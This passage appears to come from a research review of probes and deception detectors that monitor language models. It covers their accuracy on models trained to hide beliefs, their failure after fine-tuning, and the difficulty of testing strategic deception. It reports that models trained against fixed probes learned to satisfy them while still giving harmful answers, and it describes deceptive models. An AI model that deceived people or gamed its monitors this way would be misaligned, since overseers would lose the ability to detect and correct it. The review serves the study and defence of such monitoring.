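| Unrelated questions | Answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 is barely better than guessing. A detector could reach it by catching 4 per cent of lies with no false alarms. The researchers refitted every detector to each model, so an outdated probe cannot explain the drop.

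Part of the problem was the threshold for raising an alarm. The Apollo probe's AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold no longer separated the two well. Earlier work had also had problems with thresholds. Cooney and colleagues traced part of the original Apollo probe's reported success to a calibration error. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell from at least 96 per cent to 73 per cent.

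Another part of the drop came from the kind of lie. When the researchers instructed the models to hide what they believed about the user's gender, instead of training them to, the Apollo probe already scored close to chance. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85 on these instructed versions, so its lower score on the trained models is more likely due to the training.

The fourth detector, an AI judge that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. That score overstates how well it would work in general, because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

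### Probes after the model changes

If developers train a model further without updating a probe, the probe can stop detecting a signal that is still there. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that storing a model's weights less precisely did little harm to existing probes, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. In many cases, the information remained in the activations, but the direction that represented it had shifted. Retraining the probe or realigning the activations could sometimes restore the probe's accuracy.

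A probe's threshold can fail even when the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of harmless requests raise an alarm, and an update to the model then increases every score by the same amount. The ranking stays the same, but the probe raises far more false alarms. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that recalibrating the threshold on harmless examples brings the false-alarm rate back to its target. Recalibrating does not guarantee that the probe will still catch harmful requests.

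*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested an extreme case, in which training was meant to change the activations that the probes read. Models trained against fixed probes learned to satisfy them while still giving harmful answers, but harmfulness fell when the researchers updated the probes throughout training.

After this second kind of training, new probes still identified harmful content with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two original models. In a similar experiment on honesty, new probes scored 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. Training had changed the models' behaviour and stopped the fixed probes from working, but had not erased the information.

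This is good evidence that developers can refit a probe after fine-tuning, at least when they have examples with reliable labels. The researchers fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, then tested the probes on more answers of the same kind. On much harder tasks, people may not know which of the model's answers are harmful or dishonest. In that case, they cannot refit the probe in the same way or tell whether it needs refitting.

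### Readable information that the model may not use

An accurate probe does not show that the model's behaviour depends on the information the probe detects. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared what probes could detect with what affected behaviour at eight checkpoints in the training of six Pythia models, which had 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun trained probes on simple tasks with known answers, then pushed the activations along each probe's direction to see whether the model's answer changed.

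At training step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. The 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores were barely better than chance then, at 0.52, and rose to 0.91 by the end of training. Pushing activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It made the answers worse in four others, all within the first 2,000 steps. It improved them in one, but that effect was gone by the next checkpoint.

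Xun describes this as information becoming readable before it becomes causal, but the directions never reliably steered the models in these experiments. In the two largest models, the measurement noise was about twice the size of the largest effect, so small effects there could have gone unnoticed. The tasks were narrow, and a replication on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results. A comparison with probes fitted to untrained networks would also help, since Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that a probe can sometimes read an answer from such networks too.

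Early readability is an advantage for monitoring, because a monitor does not need to steer anything. But it is risky for a developer to treat the probe as a check on the mechanism. If the model's behaviour does not depend on the direction the probe reads, later training could change the behaviour without changing the probe's readings.

### Why strategic deception is hard to test

Researchers can measure whether a probe still works on harder tasks only if they know the right label for each case. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that getting these labels is the main obstacle to detecting strategic deception, in which an AI deliberately creates a false belief to achieve some goal.

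Much apparent deception may be learned behavior that involves no idea of what the other party believes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned just that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only a response to the name. A model instructed to deceive may be playing a role. Some prompts may also change what the model treats as true, in which case its false statement would not be a lie.

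Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently tell whether detectors trained on simple deception also work on strategic deception, because researchers have no examples of the strategic kind that they can label with enough confidence. A developer would need evidence that a detector works on strategic deception before taking a drastic step, such as withdrawing a model, in response to its alarm.

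A detector that reads activations can generalise only if different acts of deception have something in common internally. Smith and colleagues expect simple kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms by default. They compare this with a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. An opponent can recognise the pattern, but the program may have no component for it, because each move comes from a separate search through possible positions. Planned deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behaviour with no single internal signal for a probe to find.

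The models that Cooney and colleagues trained are a partial answer, because the researchers had evidence of what the models believed. But the models came from two closely related 27-billion-parameter base models, and the researchers had taught them what to hide. Models trained this way may differ internally from one that developed a deceptive strategy without being taught to.

Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about training AI systems to do safety research. If people cannot judge performance on the real task, they cannot directly measure whether training on an easier task has carried over to it. The researchers suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. Non-experts could supervise the model, and experts could check how well the supervision worked.

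The 25 experts interviewed for the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether training a model to be honest or to make its reasoning clear would carry over to real use.

### The experiment that is missing

To test directly whether a safety check on a simpler task holds for a harder one, researchers would verify a safety property by examining the mechanism behind it, train the model to do a harder version of the same task, and then repeat both the internal and behavioural checks. No published study appears to have done this, although one would be easy to miss because such work has no standard name.

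*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) comes closest. It identified attention heads that respond strongly to an empty reasoning section when a model receives a harmful request, and confirmed by intervention that these heads support refusal. It also found that a related internal shift persisted after researchers fine-tuned models on reasoning tasks. But this does not show that the same heads still control refusal when the model must infer the harmful goal over several steps.

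Shen's workflows would suit the full experiment because the rules are explicit and a program can detect every violation. A researcher could use tasks with one account to find the circuit that compares an agent's requests with its allowance, then train the agent on tasks with several accounts and changing permissions. A transfer test would show whether the old circuit was still faithful. Patching in the activations for a larger allowance would show whether the agent still used that comparison to decide when to stop. Training a second copy of the agent for just as long on the easy tasks would help separate the effect of harder tasks from that of further training.
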